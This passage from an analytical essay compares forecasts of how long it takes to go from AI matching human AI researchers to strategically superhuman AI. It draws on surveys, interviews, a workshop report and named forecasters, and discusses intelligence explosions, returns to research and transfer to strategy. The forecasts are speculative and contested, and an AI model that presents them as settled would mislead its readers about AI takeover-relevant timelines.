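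This is much longer than the individual forecasters' lags, even though it starts later than research parity. Its endpoint is more demanding than strategic capability, since it covers every profession. About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and they replied before ChatGPT was released.

AI Impacts also asked some of the 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey about an argument for fast takeoff. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. About half of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Someone can accept it and still expect a lag of four years, so these answers don't directly contradict those from 2022.

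More recent evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025:

| Affiliation | People interviewed |
|---|---:|
| Leading AI company | 7 |
| Formerly at a leading AI company | 4 |
| University | 9 |
| Other industry | 3 |
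| Nonprofit | 2 |

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. They mentioned limited compute as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and limited data in five.

Academics were more sceptical about automating research than people at the leading companies. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it, while several academics thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so.

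The two groups explained the divide differently. A researcher who used to work at a leading company said that people there had seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. A professor said that academic culture rewards criticism. Believers are also more likely to join AI companies, and companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Each group may therefore be biased, and the interviews can't show which is closer to the truth.

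The interviews have a more basic limitation for estimating the lag. Field and colleagues defined automated research very broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, and companies already had such AI. They defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process with exponential growth in capabilities, but exponential growth can be slow. They also asked more about the path to automated research than about the time after it. Researchers could therefore have agreed about an explosion even if one expected it to take ten weeks and another ten years.

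### Forecasters who expect a long lag

Few sceptics give a number for the lag. Reed expects AI to become capable in most fields only as people use it in those fields, which could take many years. Tadepalli doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, while Lee thinks AI might never be able to sustain itself without people. Their objections concern different endpoints, and none rules out strategically capable AI soon after research parity.

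The critic who had questioned Greenblatt's reasoning objected to the policy briefer's claim about "weeks to months". The critic doubted that AI research would be fully automated by 2029. They thought human judgement would still hold it back, and progress might be no more than about twice as fast as it was. They also said that nobody had given a good reason, in public or in private, to expect strategically superhuman agents so soon after full automation.

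The briefer replied that many supposedly fundamental weaknesses of AI had disappeared with more scale and training. Without a specific argument either way, they thought it reasonable to give superintelligence a probability of at least 10%. Even if AI could automate only the routine work, brilliant human researchers would have far more time to look for whatever was missing, so the briefer would be surprised if that stage lasted more than five years.

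This is a good argument against a lag of several decades but a weak argument for a lag of weeks. Freeing researchers from routine work would help them find a missing idea sooner, but nobody knows how long the search would take. A forecaster could accept everything in the briefer's reply and still expect a lag of three or four years.

Patel has moved towards expecting a short lag. He came to his August debate with Greenblatt expecting shortages of compute and human expert data to slow AI down, but concluded that several years of progress in one year was plausible. By November, according to Mowshowitz, he expected superintelligence by 2030.

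### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Changing the endpoint can more than double a forecaster's lag even if their view of the world stays the same. Cotra's lag is at most a year if the endpoint is research supremacy, but about two and a half years if it is production parity. Subtracting medians probably accounts for part of the gap between Greenblatt's two spring estimates.

With these differences removed, the forecasters who expect a short lag give similar estimates. Greenblatt expects about a year between fully automated research and AI that is better than people at virtually all cognitive work. Cotra expects research supremacy at most a year after parity. Lifland's estimate is one to three years, but it starts earlier, at automated coding, and ends at superintelligence.

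Definitions can't explain the whole distance from one year to ten. To compare the other causes, suppose that strategically capable AI is five years of progress beyond research parity at the historical pace. Suppose also that AI then needs some amount of practice in the real world, which can't start until the research is done. The lag in years would be:

| Pace of research after parity | No practice needed | 1 year of practice | 10 years of practice |
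|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 times the historical pace | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Historical pace | 5 | 6 | 15 |

The fastest pace is close to Greenblatt's median expectation of four or five years of progress in one year. The middle pace is METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026. Ten years of practice would cover five consecutive two-year election cycles.

In this example, disagreement about the pace of research changes the lag by four years, and disagreement about how much practice AI needs changes it by ten. A harder endpoint that required ten years of progress would add one to five years. The pace of research affects the lag most in forecasts where AI needs little practice, and hardly affects it in those where AI needs a decade of practice.

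Forecasters probably aren't spread evenly across this table. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views at the 2025 workshop on automated AI research mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levelled off much earlier. If people who doubt that research will accelerate also tend to doubt that its skills will carry over, most forecasts will be near the top left or bottom right of the table. Averaging the two groups' forecasts might then produce one that neither group holds.

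### Disagreement about returns to research

The workshop participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

| Picture | What happens | What it means for the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the work and each improvement speeds up the next | Short |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of the work, but improvements get too hard to find | Long, or the endpoint never arrives |
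| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest | Long after parity, and full automation may never arrive |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new work that only people can do | The same, though progress may still be rapid |

In the last two cases, the choice of starting point matters a lot. AI might reach parity by becoming worth more than all the human researchers while people still had an essential job. A lag measured from full automation would then never begin. So some people who reject a one-year lag may agree with Greenblatt about what would follow full automation but disagree about whether full automation will happen.

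Patel's doubts in August were partly about diminishing returns to research. He compared scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more compute and data, to Descartes's invention of the coordinate grid. Both were simple ideas available early in a field's history. He suggested that by the 2030s, AI research might be as hard as frontier mathematics is today.

Greenblatt thinks machine learning is a much shallower subject than mathematics. Its improvements usually add together, and researchers can tell when they are halfway to a goal, which mathematicians often can't. He thinks today's AI lacks good intuition about the details of experiments more than it lacks deep insight. If he is right, AI can learn much of the missing skill from small experiments that a computer can score.

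The history of reasoning models gives both of them some support. Patel pointed out that many researchers were trying to get AI to reason in 2022, but training methods that worked well arrived only once companies had far more compute. Greenblatt thinks researchers could have got interesting results with a model as old as GPT-3 if they had trained it well. Researchers would have progressed faster if their experiments had run immediately and without bugs, but plentiful compute also let them get away with mistakes. It isn't clear from this case to what extent better researchers could have made up for having fewer chips.

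METR's report gives some new evidence about returns. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson became much more optimistic about the first stage because a moderate rise in capability had added so much labour.

He changed his view of the second stage only slightly. If more labour has already helped to double the pace, limited compute can't be as strict a constraint as some economists believed. But compute could still become a strict constraint later, especially if the best new algorithms work only in larger training runs. He also became somewhat more optimistic about the third stage, because part of the recent acceleration came from improvements being easier to find than expected.

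Davidson changed his dates for automated research substantially and his odds of an intelligence explosion afterwards moderately. The evidence bears on the length of the lag, but people who agree about the evidence could still disagree about what happens when compute is the main limit.

### Disagreement about transfer to strategy

Some workshop participants thought it obvious that an AI able to automate AI research would succeed at most other things. Others thought it would remain far from capable in other fields until someone paid to collect data and adapt the AI to each one. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to two questions: how much data AI will need to learn a new task, and how often it will need the result of a real-world trial to choose what to try next.

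Greenblatt's view of fluid intelligence depends mainly on the first question. If automated researchers build an AI that learns as quickly as a talented person, it could learn politics from a modest number of conversations and negotiations. The second question would remain, because even a fast learner has to wait to see whether an ally keeps a promise.

Not everyone inside AI companies expects skill at AI research to transfer easily to other fields. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their AI to other businesses, because AI companies have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". That researcher could expect AI research to be automated soon and still think strategic skill will depend on customers who know their own fields.

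New evidence may not bring the two sides together quickly. Suppose a model writes excellent code but struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic would take this as a sign of limited general ability, while someone who expects rapid progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that better software will fix the problem. Toner and colleagues found that both sides could explain away evidence this way. Forecasters could make the disagreement easier to resolve by saying beforehand what result would change their minds. For example, they could predict how many months a new model should need to learn an unfamiliar job.

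### Track records and shared opinions

Nobody has a track record on the lag, because it hasn't begun. Forecasters' records on earlier milestones are mixed, and recently they have often expected progress to be too slow:

- In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The best models reached about a working week in November, close to that 80th percentile.
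- In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his chance of full research automation before 2028. He thought most ways of getting there by then would need a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. By spring 2026 he had changed direction, because several models in a row had beaten his expectations, as he explained for Redwood Research.
- Lifland's median date for TED-AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 that July and 2035 that November. A year later, he and his colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

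Lifland's forecast also shows that forecasters sometimes put little work into estimating the lag. In April 2025, he got his date for TED-AI by adding a year to 2030, his median date for a superhuman coder. When a forecaster gets the second date by adding a round number to the first, readers see two forecasts, but only the first is supported by evidence. Lifland later used a detailed model for both dates.

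These errors are weak evidence about the lag's length. If forecasters underestimated progress in 2026 because they underestimated how much AI would help researchers, they may also be underestimating how fast progress will be after parity. But if the error came from unexpectedly good training methods for tasks that are easy to check, it is little evidence of how quickly AI will learn strategy.

The agreement among forecasters who expect a short lag is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they influence each other. Cotra, who works at METR, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her November post. The AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he estimated how fast coding uplift was growing. In November, Lifland and colleagues included a simple model by Davidson among their methods. Greenblatt co-wrote the workshop report by Toner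 and colleagues, and he has said that he partly defers to other people in his own forecasts.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With five forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, this is about 1.5. The correlation is invented, since nobody has measured it, but even a moderate one removes much of the benefit of asking several people.

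Forecasters agree partly because they have read the same evidence, not only because of copying, and good evidence should make their estimates converge. They still disagree about some important inputs, such as how fast research taste improves. Academics may share assumptions too, and some researchers in AI Impacts' surveys may have thought about the question for only a few minutes. A useful new estimate would come from people outside both groups who specified the same two milestones, estimated the lag separately from the dates, and wrote down their answers before seeing anyone else's.
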